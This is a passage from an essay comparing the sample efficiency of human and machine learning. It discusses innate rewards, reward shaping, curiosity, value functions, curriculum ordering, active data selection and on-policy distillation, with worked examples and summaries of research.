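If the steering subsystem contains many special-purpose circuits, it should need many kinds of neuron. Neurons that connect without learning have to recognise each other, most likely by the proteins on their surfaces, so a circuit for flinching at insects needs different cells from a circuit for tasting salt. A cortex that learns its connections can work with fewer cell types, repeated many times.

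Researchers can now test this by measuring which genes are active in individual cells across a whole brain. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types. Byrnes's division predicts this, but the finding supports the claim about rewards less directly. These regions also control breathing, body temperature and hormones, and those jobs may need specialised cells that play no part in the cortex's learning. As Marblestone acknowledges, counts of cell types don't show how the cells connect or what they do.

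Fruit flies fit the theory more closely. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and outside events. Each kind signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly learns to associate smells and other cues with food or harm. This looks like a small set of predictors, each with its own training signal.

Songbirds show that a brain can also calculate a reward from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises it. Some of its dopamine neurons respond according to whether a note was closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a possible mate, these error signals fade, and it performs the song as learned so far. No outside event rewards the bird, and its genes don't contain the song, so the reward must depend on a memory. This internal reward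 lets the bird learn without a teacher's corrections, but it still practises the song thousands of times.

Newborns are drawn to patterns arranged roughly like a face, such as two dots above a line. They have had almost no chance to learn this, so they probably have an innate detector. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that a mechanism outside the cortex directs a newborn's attention to faces, which gives the cortex the experience it needs to learn about them. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that this crude detector might train a cortical area to find faces, and that social rewards might then train that area to read expressions.

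The newborns' behaviour is good evidence for the first step of that process, but it doesn't show how much data the detector saves. Nor can we conclude that genes specify the adult brain's face area just because it is in nearly the same place in different people. The area for written words is also in a consistent place, and reading is far too recent for that to be purely genetic. Marblestone and colleagues think such areas could partly reflect different local losses, although competition between neighbouring neurons might produce them too.

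### What a reward can teach

Like the scores for a mathematics problem, any pass-or-fail result carries little information when success is rare. If the chance of passing is p, an attempt carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

When one attempt in a thousand succeeds, each result carries about 0.011 bits of information on average. A thousand results therefore carry only about 11 bits, as much as the answers to eleven well-chosen yes/no questions.

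Suppose a young monkey is learning to open a nut. It has to choose a ripe nut, hold it the right way up and strike it in the right place. It has ten options for each of these three steps and at first picks at random. If only the food is rewarding, it will need about 1,000 attempts on average before its first success. If each correct step feels good in itself, and the monkey remembers the steps it has found, it can learn them one at a time, in about 10 attempts each, or 30 in total. Each of these attempts carries 0.47 bits of information, roughly 41 times as much as an attempt with the single reward.

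The number of attempts saved grows quickly with the length of the task. With six steps, the step-by-step rewards reduce a million attempts to 60, so the right rewards could in principle account for a gap as large as Patel's. But the monkey sees and feels the same nut with or without these rewards. The extra knowledge is in the innate rule that treats certain sensations as progress, so this is another way for a prior to save data. It works only when the rule fits the steps of the task. Evolution could prepare a monkey for nuts in this way, but it can't have supplied a reward for each step in solving an equation.

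A brain can also learn from many signals at once. If it had 200 independent innate signals and each fired in one moment out of a hundred, each would carry about 0.08 bits per moment, for a total of about 16. In practice the signals would overlap a great deal, since a person who flinches at a spider may also shout, sweat and step back. Even so, a learner that predicts all of them gets much more feedback than one that waits for a single score.

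The question of which rewards a learner should have is known as the optimal reward problem. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg set it out in evolutionary terms in 2010. Let F be an animal's fitness over its life. The best reward function is then

R* = the R that gives the highest average F when the animal learns from R

For a learner with a short life and limited foresight, it can be better to reward things that tend to lead to fitness, such as sweetness, warmth or play, than to reward fitness itself. An animal's number of surviving offspring is settled far too late for the animal to learn from it. This is another case of an outer loop and an inner loop, in which evolution selects the rewards and the animal learns from them.

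Rewards for progress can also go wrong. A toddler who got a reward for every step towards a toy, and no penalty for steps away from it, could collect rewards forever by walking back and forth. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of extra reward avoids this problem. It gives each situation s a score Φ(s), and whenever the learner moves from s to s′, it adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

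to the ordinary reward. Here γ is the discount that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and Φ equal to minus the distance in metres, a step from 3 metres to 2 earns 1 and a step back costs 1, so pacing earns nothing. Whatever Φ is, the best behaviour with the extra reward is also the best behaviour without it. Engineers call this reward shaping.

A good Φ speeds up learning, and a bad one can slow it down. The ideal Φ is the true value function, because the learner can then judge each action by its immediate result. Abhishek Gupta and colleagues showed in 2022 that a rough estimate can also help. If the estimate is off by no more than a known factor, the learner can safely stop exploring places too poor to be part of the best route. The amount of data it needs then depends on the size of the remaining area, which may be far smaller than the whole world. An innate sense that cliffs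 are bad and ripe fruit is good could help in a similar way, even without detailed knowledge of a particular forest.

### Curiosity

Some innate rewards could help even with tasks that never arose during evolution. Curiosity is the best-known candidate. It can lead an animal to explore a place before the animal knows what is valuable there. Reinforcement learning programs have needed something like curiosity for Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player who moves at random almost never scores.

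In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. As well as points, it got a bonus for reaching situations unlike those it had already met, both in the current game and over all of its training. Within a game, the bonus for something it had met n times was roughly proportional to 1/√n, so the hundredth visit to a room earned about a tenth of the bonus that the first did. It also learned how much weight to give the bonus, so it could explore more at some times and try harder for points at others.

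But Agent57 played for billions of frames, and each billion is more than six months of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. Curiosity helped programs learn some games that earlier programs could not, but both Agent57 and the program that Dubey and colleagues tested still needed far more play than people do.

Curiosity can also draw a learner's attention to useless information. A program rewarded for surprise may keep watching a screen of random static because it can never learn to predict the static. Similarly, Byrnes says that a mind driven only by curiosity might study the shapes of clouds forever and ignore people. He therefore thinks an innate interest in faces and speech probably has to guide curiosity, at least early in life. Later, a person may no longer need a built-in drive to seek out new information, because they can seek it out on the grounds that it has been useful before.

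### Value functions and emotion

Innate rewards are only the starting point for a learner's value function. One common way to learn a value function uses the error

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the immediate reward, V(s) is the estimated value of the old situation, and V(s′) is that of the new one. Imagine a learner driver for whom the middle of the lane has a value of 10 and the edge a value of 6. If the car drifts to the edge, r is 0 and, with γ = 1, δ is −4. The driver has learned something within a second, without hitting the kerb. Neuroscientists have a good deal of evidence that some dopamine neurons signal errors of this kind.

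Sutskever similarly told Patel that teenage drivers can correct themselves without a teacher's score because they can tell at once how badly they are driving. He thinks emotions may be a part of the human value function that evolution has fixed. He had read about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke fluently and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

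The case suggests that people need emotions to make decisions, but it is little evidence of how much data they need to learn. The man had acquired his language and knowledge before the damage, while his emotions were intact. Sutskever's account doesn't include how quickly he could learn a new skill afterwards, which we would need to know to connect emotion with sample efficiency.

Sutskever also thinks emotions are useful because they are simple. A detailed rule about which berries to eat would fail on another continent, but a general dislike of being laughed at still works in an office. He grants that simple rules also make mistakes, and suggests that hunger may be an example because it guides people badly when food is plentiful. If he is right, a few broad rewards could help with modern skills such as programming, even though evolution never prepared people for the individual steps. For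 example, a programmer may abandon a messy solution early because it makes her uneasy. But she must have learned to recognise messy solutions, so this again depends on both the innate feeling and the cortex's ability to generalise.

Language models lack much of this. Marblestone finds it remarkable that reinforcement learning works on them at all without value functions, since even the Atari programs of a decade ago estimated long-run value. Patel, citing a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, said one reason for the absence of value functions is that a model often starts on a wrong approach and then goes back, so it is hard to tell from half a solution how the whole will turn out. Sutskever expects deep learning to overcome this difficulty.

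Even so, he doesn't regard value functions as the main thing missing. He told Patel that anything one can do with a value function one can also do without it, "just more slowly". Slower learning usually means more attempts, so value functions are directly relevant to sample efficiency. But his main concern is how badly models generalise, and he doesn't claim that better rewards would fix that.

### Why Byrnes gives rewards less credit

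Marblestone relies heavily on Byrnes's model, but Byrnes doesn't think rewards explain most of the gap. He thinks the brain has a much better learning algorithm than today's networks, one that builds a model of the world and plans with it. In his view, rewards determine what the brain learns to want and, early on, what it pays attention to.

Byrnes bases this partly on comparisons between species. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and other parts that learn from scratch, makes up 22% of a frog's brain, 45% of a crocodile's, 79% of a chimpanzee's and 87% of a person's. He concludes that flexible intelligence requires a very large learning subsystem. The figures fit that view, but volume is a poor measure of what the steering subsystem contributes. A small group of cells could send a signal that saves years of trial and error, just as one line of code can change what a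 huge network learns.

Byrnes also points to people with unusual social instincts. Psychopaths can understand science, language and other people well enough to carry out elaborate plans, and many autistic people are highly intelligent although their social drives differ from the average. He doubts that any part of the social instincts is essential to general intelligence, or even that they help much. These examples are evidence against explanations that rely on shame or the pursuit of status. They are weaker evidence against explanations that rely on a basic interest in faces and voices, which many of these people may have had as infants, and they don't affect the case for curiosity.

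An interest in speech can't easily explain the gap in word counts either. It could help a baby pick out language from everything else around it, but a language model's training data already consists of language, and the model still trains on far more of it than a person takes in. Innate signals might help in other ways, by leading a child to follow a speaker's gaze and so learn what a new word refers to, or to listen more closely to the few remarks that matter most.

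GPT-BERT's results in BabyLM suggest that the choice of loss affects how much text a network needs, although its architecture also differed from the baseline's. Its two losses, for filling in masked words and for predicting the next word, are mathematically simple and apply to the whole network throughout training. Marblestone has in mind much more varied losses, and we can't tell from these results whether greater variety would reduce the amount of text needed any further.

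Evolution also used a very large number of trials to produce whatever rewards people inherit. Each life was one trial, and its result was little more than the number of surviving offspring. If our ancestors' population averaged a million animals, with a new generation every year for 500 million years, that would be 5 × 10^14 lives. Buckman considers this experience the human counterpart of pretraining.

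Engineers wouldn't necessarily have to repeat the search. If the rewards are as compact as Marblestone supposes, neuroscientists could try to read them from the brain, and programmers could copy them into any number of networks with almost no effort. Some may be easy to invent. Byrnes points out that a drive to pay attention to speech needs little more than a program that recognises whether a sound is speech, and such programs already exist. The more specific rewards would be much harder to recover. Marblestone thinks refining and testing the theory would take very large brain-mapping projects, and probably several years after that. In Asterisk, he calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

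The most direct test would compare networks with the same architecture, learning rule and data, but give only some of them innate signals like those Marblestone describes. None of the evidence from cell types, flies, birds or newborns comes from such a comparison. Ullman's hand detector comes closest, but it mainly shows that a network can learn without human labels, and it doesn't measure how many fewer hours of video the network needs because of the innate bias. Researchers could add detectors for faces, hands and gaze to a network trained on head-camera recordings like Sam's, and measure how much less video it needs to learn the same words.

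## The order and choice of experience

A baby's innate interest in faces makes it look at them, which changes the data that reaches its cortex. Newborns' blurred vision and inability to move around also change that data. Later, a child can pick up a toy, open a cupboard or ask a question. A language model usually gets its training text in random order and has no influence over what comes next. People might therefore need less data because theirs comes in a better order, or because they choose it themselves.

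### What a baby sees

Newborns see a blurred and nearly colourless world. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, review how their vision develops. At three months, babies are about a fiftieth as sensitive to contrast as adults. They can tell colours apart about as well as adults by four to six months, and their sight is nearly as sharp as an adult's by six to twelve months.

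What babies see changes as they grow. In the head-camera recordings described in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, babies under three months have a face in view for more than 15 minutes of every hour, usually within two feet. Near the first birthday, this falls to about 6 minutes. Older infants more often see other people's hands, and over 85% of the images with hands show them handling an object. Very young babies, who can't sit up or crawl, also have much the same view for long stretches.

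### Blurred pictures first

Children who are born with cataracts and have them removed later often struggle to judge how the features of a face are arranged. The usual explanation is that their brains missed a critical period for learning about faces. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) suggests instead that their vision was too sharp when they first began to see. A newborn can't see the details of a face, so it has to rely on the overall layout.

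To test the idea, researchers trained a convolutional network on faces. When it was trained on blurred images first and sharp ones later, it combined information from larger areas of the image and performed better across different amounts of blur.

Starting with blurred images has been less useful for recognising objects than for recognising faces. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained networks for 60 passes over about 40,000 photographs. One network started with strongly blurred images and saw only sharp ones during the last 20 passes. It was barely better at recognising blurred objects than a network that had never seen blurred images. A network that saw a mix of blurred and sharp images throughout training recognised blurred objects about as well as people do. The first network may have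 forgotten what it learned from the blurred images, much as the network that learned about penguins forgot about other animals. But this wouldn't explain why the face network did better.

Jinsi and colleagues found that training a network on blurred pictures first made it more accurate at naming over 500 kinds of object, but only when the pictures were greyscale. The advantage also shrank when they adjusted the learning rate during training, as engineers normally do, so starting with blur may have partly made up for poor training settings.

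Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, got stronger results by copying the development of contrast and colour vision as well as sharpness. They compressed 25 years of development into one training run, with each pass over the images representing about two months. They tested the networks on pictures with conflicting cues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. Adults go by the shape about 96% of the time, while a network trained on 1.5 million sharp images did so 34% of the time. Training on the same images with the developmental schedule raised this to 70%, and raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 63% to 65%. Other settings raised the share of shape-based answers to as much as 90%, but settings that favoured shape more strongly tended to lower accuracy.

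Copying only the development of contrast vision raised the share of shape-based answers to 73%, compared with 41% for copying only the development of sharpness. The network relied less on shape when the researchers shuffled the stages, so their order mattered too.

A gain of two percentage points in accuracy from the same images is a small improvement in sample efficiency. The improvement is much larger for recognising objects by shape, because networks trained on far more data did worse at this. The schedule also made networks better at recognising distorted pictures, so it might help explain why young children can already recognise such pictures almost as well as adults, despite having seen much less.

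### Video in the order babies saw it

In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues used video from babies' head cameras to test how the order of visual experience affects a network's learning. They had about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. The network saw a tenth of each short clip and learned to reconstruct the rest. It trained in three stages of equal length, and the researchers varied which video it got at each stage.

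In one test, they took clips from other collections and checked whether the clip that the network represented most similarly showed the same kind of action:

| Training video | Handling objects (10 kinds of action) | YouTube clips (101 kinds of action) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Youngest babies first | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| All ages mixed throughout | 20.7% | 22.8% |
| Adults first, then older babies | 19.1% | 21.7% |
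| Oldest babies first | 17.7% | 20.8% |

The natural order was clearly better than the reverse, but only slightly better than a mixture. After two stages, the network that started with the youngest babies scored 21.3% and 22.3%, about the same as the network trained on the mixture scored after three. The natural order therefore needed about a third less training to reach that level.

Even this advantage depended on the training method. It shrank with longer training, and the natural and reversed orders gave similar results on a toy-recognition test when the model was trained with AdamW, a more elaborate form of gradient descent. The difference also shrank a lot when Sheybani and colleagues used frames with similar amounts of detail, or single frames without movement. They conclude that the youngest babies' video helps because it is simple and changes slowly. If so, engineers could get the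 same benefit by starting with any simple, slowly changing video.

### When a curriculum helps

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), the largest general study of curricula for image recognition, found that no order of images reliably beat ordinary training when networks made around 100 passes over the data. The researchers trained over 25,000 networks. They sorted images from easy to hard, from hard to easy or at random, and tried 180 schedules for adding them to the training set. Some schedules did better than the average ordinary run, but so, by chance, did the best of an equally large number of ordinary runs.

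One reason may be that networks already learn in a consistent order without being given a curriculum. Wu and colleagues found that similar networks learn the same images early and the same ones late, even when the images arrive in random order. A gradient step on an image that is still too hard may do little, but the image will come up again later in training.

Starting with easy images did help when training lasted only one to five passes, or when many of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, some of the best schedules left out the mislabelled images. A curriculum can therefore help a learner that sees most things once, as language models do. Apart from replay, a brain also experiences each moment only once, so order may matter more to a brain than to a network that makes 100 passes.

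In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. They sorted text by measures such as variety of vocabulary and how far a program could compress it. Models trained on the better schedules matched or nearly matched a randomly ordered baseline in 18% to 45% fewer steps. Each step used new text, so the baseline needed 1.2 to 1.8 times as much data. When the models had to read all of the same 10 billion tokens in strict order, most of the lead disappeared by the end. Starting with easy text and then switching to random order improved scores by up to 3.5%. But Zhang and colleagues tried many schedules and trained only one model on each, so some of the best results may be luck, as in the image study.

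Larger models may benefit less from a curriculum. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that models go through the same phases of learning whatever the order, and that order affects the stability of training less as models get bigger. In BabyLM, most curricula made no consistent difference, and *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) suggests this is because most of the text was already simple speech.

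A saving of less than twofold is tiny compared with a gap of at least 55,000-fold in word counts. Sorting documents by difficulty is cruder than good teaching, so these experiments don't show the most that ordering could achieve. But children learn their first language without a syllabus, and much of what they hear is adult conversation that nobody has arranged for them.

### Choosing what to learn from

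Choosing which examples to see can, at least in theory, save far more data than changing their order. Suppose a learner controls a dial with settings from 0 to 1,000 and must find the setting above which a lamp comes on. The learner can try 500 first. If the lamp comes on, the cut-off is below 500, so the learner tries 250. Each trial halves the remaining range, and ten trials narrow it to less than one unit, because 2^10 is 1,024.

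A learner who sees the lamp at random settings has to wait for examples that happen to fall close to the cut-off. Only one example in a thousand falls within the unit just above it, so this takes about 1,000 examples on average, and about 3,000 for 95% confidence. If ε is the precision as a fraction of the dial, then

chosen trials ≈ log₂(1/ε), random examples ≈ 1/ε

Reaching a precision of one part in a million takes 20 chosen trials or about a million random examples. This 50,000-fold reduction is close to the lowest estimate of the gap in word counts. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* therefore grants that choosing one's own data could, in theory, account for the whole gap between people and networks.

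But the saving depends on the problem. Suppose the lamp comes on at just one of the 1,000 settings. Each failed trial rules out only one setting, so trying them in turn takes about 500 trials, half as many as with random examples. Choice adds nothing if random examples are already as informative as possible. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible rules, each random example eliminated half of those remaining, and no yes/no question can do better on average.

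Unreliable answers also reduce the benefit. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, the learner needs about twice as many trials, which is still very few. The benefit shrinks much more when the answers are least reliable near the cut-off, where trials would otherwise be most useful. If the lamp is on 51% of the time just above the cut-off and 49% of the time just below, a trial there gives about 0.0003 bits of information, and the learner needs thousands of trials to tell one side from the other.

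Control over one's own experience is not enough to make learning efficient, because the learner also has to know what to ask. This depends on prior knowledge, since halving the range works only for someone who already assumes that there is a single cut-off. In the video game experiments, DDQN controlled every move but learned far more slowly than people, and even EMPA, with its built-in knowledge of objects, did far worse when it explored at random.

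### What children choose

Children often seem to choose their experiences poorly. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that they will watch the same video hundreds of times and seem to explore a new game or computer mostly at random, where an adult would learn faster by thinking about what to try. The essay concludes that the data children choose isn't good enough to explain how little of it they need.

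The point about repetition is weaker than it looks. If the lamp is wrong one time in ten, trying the same setting three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. A video is the same every time, but a child who didn't follow the story at first may understand more on the fifth viewing. Networks also learn more from a text when they are trained on it several times. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which draws on head-camera images of infants' mealtimes, presents repeated views of individual objects as a way to generalize from little data. A baby may see one cup many times before seeing many different cups. Still, hundreds of viewings are probably more than any child needs to follow a story, and the child may just enjoy the video.

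Toddlers' views of objects also seem to be better training data than adults' views. Sheybani and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Sven Bambach and others recorded toddlers and adults in the same surroundings. A network fine-tuned on the toddlers' images classified objects better than one fine-tuned on the adults'. Toddlers hold things close, so an object fills more of the picture and stands out from the background. Most of their images of an object were nearly alike, but the rest covered a wider range of views than the adults' images. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) also finds more variety in infants' views than in their parents'.

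The network in Bambach's experiment benefited from choices it had not made. Someone who watched another person try the ten dial settings would benefit in the same way, by learning the cut-off without choosing the settings.

Choice is less likely to explain the gap in language than the gap in games. A toddler can decide which toy to turn over, but adults choose most of the words the toddler hears. Children can ask questions and ignore talk they don't understand, which might make their few million words a year more useful. But those choices would have to be close to ideal to account for a 55,000-fold difference, and nothing about children's behaviour suggests that they are.

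### Learning from one's own attempts

A learner's mistakes also affect what it experiences next. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that people mostly learn from their own attempts, which lets them look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes. Researchers call this on-policy learning. Pretraining is mostly off-policy, because the model learns from text that people wrote. The commenter predicts that a shift to on-policy training will reduce the amount of data and the number of weights needed.

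A recording of a good driver rarely shows a car drifting towards the kerb, so a program that only imitates the recording may not learn how to recover. Suppose the program makes a mistake in 1% of steps. It will spend about one step in every 100 off course if it always recovers at once, but an average of 37 of the first 100 if it never recovers. A few examples of how to correct its own mistakes could therefore improve its driving more than many extra hours of recorded good driving.

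On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. A small student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then reduces

the average over the student's answers of Σ [ln p(student) − ln p(teacher)]

where the sum runs over the tokens in an answer. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 3.9 to the sum, and training makes the student less likely to write it in that position. If both gave it 0.5, it adds nothing.

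The student model gets feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer, so it should need far fewer attempts than in ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the student generates these attempts itself, needing fewer saves computing but doesn't by itself reduce the data needed from the world. The student may also need fewer examples from human experts, because the teacher model takes their place. But the teacher had to learn the skill from its own data, so the two models together may need as much data as before. A company training the world's best model also has no stronger teacher to use.

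People's teachers also pass on what they learned from their own experience, so a fair comparison would count the teacher's data for both people and models or for neither. In the BabyLM interaction track, small models that received feedback from a larger one did no better than a plain model trained on a fixed corpus, but they may have been too small to produce attempts worth correcting.

A model could also be its own teacher. It would answer questions about a document from memory, then calculate how likely each token would have been with the document in its prompt. Training on the difference would move what the model can do in context into its weights, without help from a stronger model. Models often use facts more flexibly from a prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning, so this method could reduce the number of documents needed. To measure the reduction, researchers would have to train models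 with both methods on documents from the same set and compare how many each method needs to reach the same score.
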